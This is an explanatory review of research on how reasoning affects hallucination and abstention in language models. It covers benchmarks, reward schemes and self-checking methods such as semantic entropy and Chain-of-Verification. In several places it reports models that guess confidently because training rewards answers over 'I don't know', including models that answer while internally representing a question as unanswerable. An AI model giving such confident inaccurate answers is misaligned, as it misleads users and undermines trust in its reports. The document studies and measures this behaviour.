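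On Natural Questions, thinking corrects about as many answers as it spoils. It corrected 9.4% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers and spoiled 8.1%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 5 to 17% and spoiled less than 2% at every model size. A mathematics problem contains what the model needs to derive the answer, whereas thinking longer about a half-remembered fact adds no evidence. When asked which country administers Christmas Island, one model correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. When thinking spoiled a right answer, the trace often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

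Some of these reversals must be due to chance, because the models pick tokens with some randomness. If a model gets a question right half the time in either mode, its answer will go from right to wrong in a quarter of cases. The study does not report how often answers changed between two runs in the same mode, which would show how many reversals to expect by chance. It also counted "I don't know" as wrong, so some of the answers that went from right to wrong may be abstentions rather than hallucinations.

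MARGO, a proposed training method, builds on a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Normally all the answers in a group include thinking, so they are compared only with other answers that include it. MARGO puts six answers with thinking and two without into each group.

A right answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer −1, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. An answer's credit is its reward minus the group's average, ignoring a scaling step. Suppose direct answers to a question are always right and answers with thinking are right half the time. If every answer in the group uses thinking, the average is 0, so a right answer gets a credit of 1 and a wrong one −1. MARGO's group mixes both kinds of answer, which raises the average to 0.25, so a right answer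 with thinking gets only 0.75 and a wrong one −1.25. Training therefore discourages thinking when it does worse than answering directly.

Over six sets of factual questions, MARGO raised average accuracy with thinking from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training questions reached only 23.3% and 27.9%. For the 4B model, MARGO also reduced the share of spoiled answers on all three sets where the researchers checked this. It had to be trained on questions where the two modes differed sharply, since the 4B model's average hardly changed when the questions were selected at random. These gains in accuracy are little evidence about abstention, because MARGO penalizes "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer.

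Reasoning can also produce errors about facts that the model gets right when asked separately. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,500 problems to two Qwen3 models with 4 billion weights each, and had a much larger model find the step where each wrong solution first went wrong. If that step stated a false fact, they asked the small model about that fact in a separate question. The small model answered nearly 70% of these questions correctly, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding reasoning had misled it. However, a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck, and they did not repeat the step in its original context to measure how often that happens. The problems also came from a collection that they use elsewhere for mathematical training, so many of the facts may be mathematical rather than details such as birthdays.

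Their training remedy rewards reasoning steps that agree with the model's other attempts at the same problem. On the hallucination test HaluEval, the base version of Qwen3-4B scored 52.4% with this method, 51.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 54.3% with a rival method.

### Questions that a model should not answer

A vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog. Nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some lack necessary context, as the prednisone question does, or leave the user's intention unclear. Others have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training.

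This benchmark counts a reply as abstention if it says "I don't know", asks for the missing detail, or corrects the false premise. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from to see how training a model to reason affects abstention.

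| Percent | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (trained to reason) | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B (trained to reason) | 80 | 43 |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 points. It also fell in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help most. One problem was to find how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, but the researchers had deleted the details needed to work it out. In its trace, s1.1 wrote that the ladder's length was missing, tried several lengths, and still chose one of the multiple-choice options.

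Models often express doubt in their reasoning traces. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models acknowledge uncertainty in 25 to 85% of responses, compared with 4 to 28% for ordinary models, but that confidence calibration is about the same for both.

The 24 points may overstate the effect of reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues added the words "Final Answer" after each reasoning trace, which invites a definite answer, while the original models answered in the usual way. They ran OpenAI's o1 without this addition, and its recall was 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason.

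More reasoning did not restore the abstentions. Raising the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved accuracy on mathematics and science, but abstention stayed level or got worse. The pattern for o1 was irregular, with recall on the science questions rising from 63% at low effort to 78% at medium, then falling to 60% at high.

The model pairs in the table have different weights, so comparing them measures the combined effect of reasoning training and thinking. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 13 models whose thinking can be switched on and off. When the models had no documents to consult, thinking lowered their rate of correct abstention by 14 points on average. In 372 cases thinking changed an abstention into a denial of the question's premise, and in 51 cases it did the reverse. Kirichenko and colleagues count some of these denials as abstentions, so the measured harm may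 differ between the two benchmarks.

When models were given retrieved documents, thinking raised correct abstention by 11.6 points on average in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by 11.6 points in the other seven. On medical questions, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that thinking made Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain.

Whether thinking makes a model abstain more or less depends on the model. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked models 350 short questions about invented or very obscure things. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking than without, especially on real but obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's models abstained less. Differences in how developers train the models are an obvious possible explanation.

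### Training that rewards only right answers

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards the model only when its final answer matches the known one. The training problems all have answers, so "I don't know" is never rewarded. This encourages guessing in the same way as tuning a model for a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for this effect in Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a copy after each training stage. In the final stage, which uses such rewards, abstention recall fell from 53% to 51% in the small model and from 67% to 66% in the large one. These drops are in the predicted direction but much smaller than the 20- and 28-point drops in DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, which learned to reason by imitating traces from other models. If rewards caused those larger drops, the two models must have learned the habit of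 always answering from the traces.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on competition mathematics and rewarded only right answers, although every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

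They then made 10% of the problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a number, and repeated the training, rewarding "I don't know" on those problems. The table gives percentages after ordinary training and after training that included the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable word problems | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
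| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

Adding a small share of unanswerable problems to training can make abstaining the better choice on hard problems. Let q be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and p the chance that the model solves it if it is answerable. The average reward is (1 − q)p for answering and q for saying "I don't know". In ordinary training q is zero, so abstaining is never rewarded. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, abstaining has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. A model that can partly tell which problems are unanswerable has reason to abstain more selectively.

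The 99% score on factual questions comes from a set containing only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. The only answerable questions on which Shi and colleagues measured accuracy were in mathematics. Their experiment is good evidence that the choice of rewards can suppress or restore abstention in small models, but it doesn't show whether the models would still answer ordinary factual questions.

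*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also rewarded "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. How much a model writes may also matter. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models write at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, and that rewarding efficient reasoning improved their abstention.

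If rewards are the cause, models might answer a question even when their internal states indicate that it is unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to abstain when it is not.

Models can also be asked to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt telling models to reply "I don't know" when there was too little evidence, and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, incomplete or based on a wrong assumption. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often with this prompt, with no significant increase in needless abstentions. The researchers doubt that it fixes how models reason about uncertainty. The test was also favorable, because the prompt described several of the kinds of question in the benchmark. Still, a model that abstains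 more when told to must have some ability to spot such questions, so its failure to abstain is partly due to its default behavior.

### Longer answers contain more claims

The best-known results on reasoning and hallucination are those OpenAI published in April 2025 for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than models without reasoning, but these results compare only reasoning models, since o1 is one too. o3 also gave more correct answers than o1 (59% compared with 47%). OpenAI's explanation was that o3 tends to make more claims overall, both true and false.

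On short questions like these, a model makes more claims mostly by abstaining less. If all the figures are shares of the same questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of them, and o3 to only 8%. Later models have largely reversed this trend. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors as o4-mini because it abstained far more often, and Gemini 4 Carbon gives few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience.

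To test long answers, Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the model must cite sources for its factual claims. A grading system picks up to five claims from each reply, looks up the cited sources, and reads them in full where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source does not support it. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that are hallucinated. For programming, it is the share of replies with any invented package, function or installation command.

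| Hallucination rate (%), thinking off → on | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 52.8 → 46.9 | 46.4 → 33.5 | 56.4 → 55.7 |
| Research questions | 91.1 → 87.3 | 79.4 → 75.3 | 90.1 → 88.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 92.8 → 83.8 | 72.7 → 74.0 | 89.0 → 88.1 |
| Programming | 50.3 → 41.2 | 36.8 → 32.2 | 67.8 → 74.6 |
| Average | 71.8 → 64.8 | 58.8 → 53.8 | 75.8 → 76.8 |

Thinking helped both OpenAI models and made no meaningful difference to DeepSeek, which the researchers tested as DeepSeek Chat (thinking off) and DeepSeek Reasoner (thinking on). DeepSeek's average is worse with thinking only because of programming, where a single invented function makes the whole reply count as a hallucination. If thinking led it to write longer programs, that alone could explain the rise, since each extra function call is another chance to invent a function.

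These rates are high partly because even a true statement fails if the cited paper does not support it. Unsupported content was far more common than wrong references. Web search helped more than thinking did. Search lowered the rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best result in the February 2026 paper, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking.

A model's hallucination rate can fall while its number of false claims rises. On the legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 46.2% at low reasoning effort to 44.8% at high effort, but its checkable claims rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so its false claims rose from about 550 to 650. The real increase could be larger, because the grading system takes at most five claims from each reply. GPT-5.2 improved on both measures between no reasoning and high effort. Its rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%, and its false claims fell from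 about 590 to 380, even though its checkable claims rose from 1,267 to 1,477. However, its rate was higher at medium effort than at low effort.

### Do the gains outweigh the losses?

Whether reasoning seems to help depends on the task, the model and what the benchmark counts.

| Task | Models | Measure | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Qwen3, five sizes | Right answers | Up 4 to 7 points |
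| Unanswerable questions of many kinds | Two open models, before and after reasoning training | Correct abstentions | Down 20 and 28 points |
| Unanswerable questions without documents | 13 models, thinking off and on | Correct abstentions | Down 14 points |
| Short questions on obscure or invented things | GPT-5.2 | Abstentions | Up |
| The same questions | DeepSeek | Abstentions | Down |
| Long answers, mostly with citations | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | Hallucination rate | Down 7 and 5 points |
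| The same questions | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Hallucination rate | Up 1 point |

The net score, right answers minus wrong ones, combines recall and abstention. Right, wrong and withheld answers add up to 100%, so the change in the net score equals twice the change in right answers plus the change in abstentions. Reasoning therefore raises the net score only if right answers rise by more than half the drop in abstentions. Between o1 and o3 on PersonQA, right answers rose by 12 points and abstentions apparently fell by 29, so the net score fell by 5, from 31 to 26. The experiments that found recall gains mostly reported only right answers, so the net effect is unknown.

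Kirichenko and colleagues' figures allow a similar estimate for questions that have no answer. DeepSeek R1 Distill's accuracy was 3 points higher than its original model's, and its abstention recall was 20 points lower. If the models attempt every answerable question, each point of accuracy adds 2 points to the net score on those questions, because it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Each lost abstention subtracts 1 point on unanswerable questions. If a share u of the questions is unanswerable, the gain is 6(1 − u) and the loss is 20u, so the net score falls when u is above about 23%. For s1.1, the threshold is about 26%.

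Reasoning training would thus have raised both models' net scores for a user who rarely asks unanswerable questions. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right one gains, the break-even points drop to about 14% and 17%. No such limit applies to a model that becomes more accurate and also abstains more often when it reasons, and GPT-5.2's results on obscure facts and legal cases suggest that training can produce such a model.

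## Does it help to have the model check its own answer?

If you ask a chatbot for someone's birthday three times and get three different dates, you can see that it is guessing. Developers can automate this kind of check without retraining the model. They can sample several answers and take the most common one, measure how much the answers disagree, ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, or have it answer separate questions about the claims in a draft. These methods all take extra computation and give the model no outside information.

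### Taking the most common answer

A model that reasons in writing normally produces one chain-of-thought and one answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed sampling several chains-of-thought for the same question and returning the most common final answer. This method, called self-consistency, clearly outperformed a single chain-of-thought on reasoning tasks with all four models in the study.

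Voting works when different sound solutions lead to the same answer and mistakes lead to many different ones, as in arithmetic. But voting can make a model less accurate. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and the majority of nine samples decides. If each sample is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time. A fact that the model recalls in 5 of 100 attempts counts as a success under pass@100, but it will almost never win a vote.

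Voting also returns an answer even when the most common answer has only three votes out of ten. To make the model abstain on doubtful questions, a developer needs to measure how much the samples disagree.

### Measuring disagreement between answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) compares the response that the user would see with other responses to the same prompt. One version uses a small language model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. The probability of a contradiction is the suspicion score (*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, 2025). Another version prompts a large language model to compare the texts, which worked best but needed a lot of computation. In tests on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, SelfCheckGPT beat the other detectors in the study.

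Comparing wording alone would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured disagreement between meanings. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, given the question. Semantic entropy is the entropy, a standard measure of spread, of the resulting groups:

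SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The sum runs over the meanings c, and p(c) is the probability of each. If the model's token probabilities are available, p(c) is the total probability of the sampled answers with that meaning, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the meanings add up to 1. Otherwise p(c) can be the share of samples with that meaning, which worked about as well.

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question about someone's birthday. Six name one date, three name another and one names a third. Then

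SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

If all ten answers name the same date, semantic entropy (SE) = −(1 × ln 1) = 0, and if all ten name different dates, SE = ln 10 = 2.30. If a developer set the limit at 0.5, the system would abstain when only six of the ten answers named the same date, whereas self-consistency would return that date.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google queries and school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer.

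Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the other way round, so the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. Long answers are harder to group, because two biographies rarely imply each other even if both are accurate. The researchers therefore had a model split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then measured how much new answers to those questions disagreed.

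Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and grouping them by meaning adds between 18 and 90 comparisons, depending on how many meanings there are. Kalai and colleagues tested a check that uses only two samples and so takes less compute.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A check that takes much less compute is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. The probability of the token "True" is then the confidence score. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced this score, called P(True), in 2022. It takes one more prompt and requires access to token probabilities. Without that access, one can ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

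In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.698, even though the prompt included the ten sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples. It did better with larger models. A classifier trained on the models' hidden states scored 0.687.

Semantic entropy and P(True) both did worse in later tests. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty on four tasks. One task used answers in which human annotators had marked departures from a supplied text. The other three were short factual questions, long factual answers, and questions about things that do not exist, where the right response is to reject the premise. The table gives the average AUROC across Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2.

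| Measure | Supplied text | Short answers | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Average agreement between pairs of samples | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Disagreement between samples was most informative for questions with short factual answers, which Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for. On the supplied texts, semantic entropy did worse than guessing, and flagging the longest answers did much better. A likely reason is that Agnimo and colleagues compared whole answers of about 200 tokens without splitting them into claims. Few answers that long would imply each other, so nearly every sample would form its own group. The number of groups alone had an AUROC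 of 0.48 on this task, which fits that explanation.

The probability that the model assigns to its answer beat semantic entropy on all four tasks, and it needs no extra samples. The models tested were small ones from 2023 that got only 7 to 13% of the short questions right, so newer ones may assess themselves better. The benchmark also used a small model to group answers, whereas Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5. However, *BEACON* (2026), which presents a rival detector, also reports low AUROCs on its own benchmark, at 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for stand-ins for SelfCheckGPT.

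### What a confidence filter gains and loses

A score can prevent hallucinations only if a system acts on it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-14B answer factual questions with its thinking mode off. A filter then showed only the answers whose estimated chance of being right exceeded a threshold, 65% in one run and 85% in another.

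The simplest filter used P(True) as it stood. A second used a calibrated version. If z is the difference between the model's raw scores for "True" and "False", the calibrated probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β))

where the researchers chose α and β to fit the model's actual record on 500 other questions. Calibration changes how many answers clear the threshold, but not which answers rank above others, so the AUROC stayed at 0.779 on TriviaQA.

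The third filter was a trained selector. The researchers collected four answers to each of 2,000 questions, marked them right or wrong, and trained a small add-on to the model to predict the mark from the question and answer. The model that wrote the answers stayed the same. The table shows the results per 100 questions, averaged over the two thresholds.

| Filter | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
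| TriviaQA, P(True) | 45.7 | 25.3 | 29.0 |
| TriviaQA, calibrated P(True) | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| TriviaQA, trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| NQ-Open, P(True) | 15.0 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| NQ-Open, calibrated P(True) | 3.9 | 6.8 | 89.3 |
| NQ-Open, trained selector | 5.4 | 4.1 | 90.5 |

Uncalibrated P(True) was badly overconfident. More than a third of the TriviaQA answers it rated above the thresholds were wrong. Calibration removed most of those errors but also about two thirds of the right answers. At the 85% threshold, the calibrated filter accepted only two of 2,000 answers. The trained selector gave about as few wrong answers as the calibrated filter and 11 more right ones per 100 questions, because it was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (its AUROC was 0.852).

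The selector gained less on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions on which the researchers had neither trained nor calibrated it. They scored a right answer as 1 − t and a wrong one as −t, where t is the threshold. By this measure, all three filters did worse on NQ-Open than a system that always abstains, which scores 0. This was partly because the grading software accepted only exact matches with the reference answers. A reviewer checked 150 responses from both sets and found that 40 the software had marked wrong were right. With those corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open was too close to 0 to distinguish from always abstaining.

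Terven and colleagues also tried to train the model itself to abstain, using reinforcement learning that penalized wrong answers. They compared several versions of this training and found no consistent gain from any of the changes. The twelve runs took 23.7 hours on one machine, while training the selector three times took 1.9 hours.

The same decision can be made with prompts alone. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, proposed "chain-of-self-questioning", which works in three stages:

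1. The model lists the pieces of information it needs to answer the question.
2. For each piece, it states a factual claim and its confidence in that claim, from 0 to 100.
3. If the average confidence is at least 90, the model answers using the claims that passed. Otherwise the system replies "I don't know".

Şenol tested 11 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5, on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Five of the models also answered 300 questions from Natural Questions in their own words. The baseline was a chain-of-thought prompt that did not allow the models to abstain.

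| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, baseline | 86.9 | 13.1 | 0 | 73.8 |
| TruthfulQA, self-questioning | 78.7 | 8.9 | 12.3 | 69.8 |
| Natural Questions, baseline | 58.8 | 41.2 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Natural Questions, self-questioning | 55.6 | 27.4 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

On TruthfulQA, the procedure cut wrong answers by a third, and every model gave fewer of them. But in 69% of the cases where it abstained, the baseline had been right. Abstaining at random would have been worse, withholding a right answer 87% of the time, but the net score still fell by 4 points. Using the procedure there is only worthwhile if a wrong answer is about twice as bad as a right one is good. On Natural Questions, where the models were wrong much more often, the procedure removed about four wrong answers for every right one it lost.

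The baseline makes it hard to say what caused the improvement. Models could abstain when self-questioning but not in the baseline, so a simple instruction to abstain when unsure might have achieved some of the same effect. In the multiple-choice test, the baseline prompt also included an instruction to think silently and return only a letter, so the models had no visible reasoning. Eight of the 11 models, including Mistral 7B and GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0 and 89.2% when answering directly. Such similar scores would be surprising from such different models, so something about the test itself may limit the scores.

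Raising the threshold for the models' stated confidence from 50 to 80 barely changed the results, because the models gave similar figures most of the time. An average can also hide one weak claim, since confidences of 100, 100, 100 and 60 average 90. Şenol counts three stages per question, but the second stage needs a separate prompt for each piece of information, so a question with four pieces takes six prompts instead of one.

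### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, that answer wins the vote unanimously, no sample contradicts it, and its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their semantic entropy method does not address such errors. It targets wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in sampling, which they call confabulations. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that SelfCheckGPT also misses errors that repeat across samples.

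The cause of an error affects whether repeated sampling will expose it. If the model never learned a person's birthday, its guesses tend to vary from sample to sample, but a misconception that appears throughout the training text can produce the same false answer every time.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured how often Llama 3 8B repeats its errors on questions from SQuAD. The model answered each question ten times, and for about 12% of its hallucinations all ten answers were identical. The share for which all ten answers had the same meaning must be at least that high, because some answers will have differed only in wording.

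More samples would expose some of these errors. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it 11% of the time, but twenty only 1% of the time. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, even twenty samples will usually all agree. The study's remedy is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is unsure.

P(True) doesn't depend on the model's answers disagreeing with each other, so it could in principle catch an error the model repeats. But a model that has learned a misconception may also rate it as true. In Şenol's test on common misconceptions, where models stated their confidence, about two thirds of the wrong answers remained.

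### Checking claims without the draft in view

An error that recurs whenever the model answers one question may disappear when it answers a different one. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a procedure on this idea:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would check the claims in it.
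3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

For example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton when asked to name politicians born in New York. It answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born, and the revised list left her out.

The researchers tested whether letting the model see the draft during step 3 makes a difference. In the "joint" version, the model writes and answers the questions in one go, with the draft in its context. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other questions. Another version adds a prompt after each check to compare the result with the draft. All versions used Llama 65B, an early open model, without search. The table shows the percentage of listed names or stated facts that were correct.

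| Version | People by profession and birthplace | Members of Wikipedia categories | Facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17 | 12 | 56 |
| Checked with the draft in view | 29 | 15 | 61 |
| Checked without the draft | 32 | 22 | 64 |
| Checked without the draft, then compared | not reported | not reported | 71 |

Checking helped on all three tasks, and hiding the draft added between 3 and 7 points. On the Wikipedia categories, with the draft hidden, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. A yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" contains the claim under test, and the researchers saw that ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether or not they were true. P(True) has the same weakness, because it always shows the model the answer it is judging.

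Revision also removed correct answers. When the model listed people with a given profession and birthplace, checking without seeing the draft reduced the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.79, but correct names also fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Biographies lost a smaller share of their true facts. With the final comparison step, these fell from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while false facts fell from roughly 7 to 3.5. A draft with ten check questions takes 13 prompts in the factored version and 23 with the comparisons, although many of these can run at the same time.

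The best evidence that separate questions catch errors is that models answer them more accurately than the original question. Only about 17% of the names in the lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues asked small reasoning models separately about facts they had misstated, the models got most of them right. Many errors therefore come from the context in which a model states a fact, and asking about the fact in a new context can expose them even if resampling the original answer would not.

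The evidence for hiding the draft is weaker. The two list tasks had only 56 and 55 test questions, so differences of 3 to 7 points could partly be due to chance. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not sample each draft repeatedly, so they could not tell how many of the errors they caught would have passed a consistency check. This could be tested directly by collecting wrong answers that a model repeats in all ten samples and counting how many are caught by the separate questions.

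Asking check questions separately cannot catch an error that is stored in the model's weights and appears however the question is worded. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers for this reason, especially in specialized fields such as engineering. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest using a search engine to answer the check questions.

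## Can a system prompt make a model admit that it does not know?

Adding "If you are not sure, say so" to the system prompt takes almost no extra computation, unlike sampling, voting and verification. It also addresses a known cause of hallucination, since models learn to guess in training because guessing scores better than abstaining.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. In a September 2025 OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague. It doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so a model can't work out how sure it needs to be before answering. The preprint proposes more exact wording for the question or the system prompt, which tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated percentage and lists the points for a right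 answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

The same preprint opens with an example in which the researchers asked a model for a birthday and told it to reply only if it knew the date, but the model guessed anyway.

### What a useful instruction has to do

A model that abstained at random on a fifth of all questions would give a fifth fewer wrong answers, but it would also give a fifth fewer right ones. An instruction does better than this only if it makes the model withhold a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. A study that reports only the drop in wrong answers can't show whether an instruction does this.

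Studies of plain instructions rarely report both the share of wrong answers that become abstentions and the share of right answers that do. *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, a small personal project, measured both for nine open models on 247 obscure questions based on random Wikipedia pages. It compared a system prompt that only specified the answer format with one that also told the model to leave the answer blank when uncertain. With the second prompt, 17.4% of the previously wrong answers became abstentions or expressions of doubt, compared with 9.5% of the previously right ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3.9 to 11.8 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

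Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model was wrong to begin with. If it gives *r* right and *w* wrong answers per 100 questions, the instruction changes the net score by

0.174*w* − 0.095*r*

If the model starts with 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones, the instruction raises the net score by 6.6 points. If it starts with 20 wrong and 80 right, the score falls by 4.1, because the model has many more right answers to lose. The instruction breaks even when about 35% of the original answers are wrong, or about 15% if a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one earns. A developer whose users mostly ask easy questions could therefore make a product worse with this instruction, even though on average it removes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

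The instruction's effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's open GPT-oss models showed no evidence of withholding wrong answers more often than right ones. Llama-405B and Qwen-72B were the best at withholding wrong answers while keeping right ones, and they were also the most accurate models without the instruction. DeepSeek's reasoning models were closer to GPT-oss, which fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that models trained to reason abstain less.

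### How sure is sure enough?

A system prompt that tells a model to say "I don't know" if it is not sure doesn't specify how sure it must be to answer. Stating a penalty for wrong answers sets that threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0, then answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L).

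The rule is easier to remember as odds of being right, which must be better than L to one. With a penalty of 3, the odds must be better than three to one, or a probability above 75%. Copying the wording from OpenAI's preprint would introduce an error, because the preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.

Scoring can also reward abstention instead of punishing errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" earns t. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, so answering beats abstaining only when p exceeds t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is the penalty system with L = t/(1 − t). Offering 75% credit for "I don't know" therefore creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues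 used the credit version in their experiment because they found it simpler to understand, and a small comparison suggested that models do about as well with either.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since inventing an elevator's load limit does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. If the prompt states the penalty, one model could in principle be the best choice for both uses, because it can adjust how confident it must be before it answers.

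### Telling four models the penalty

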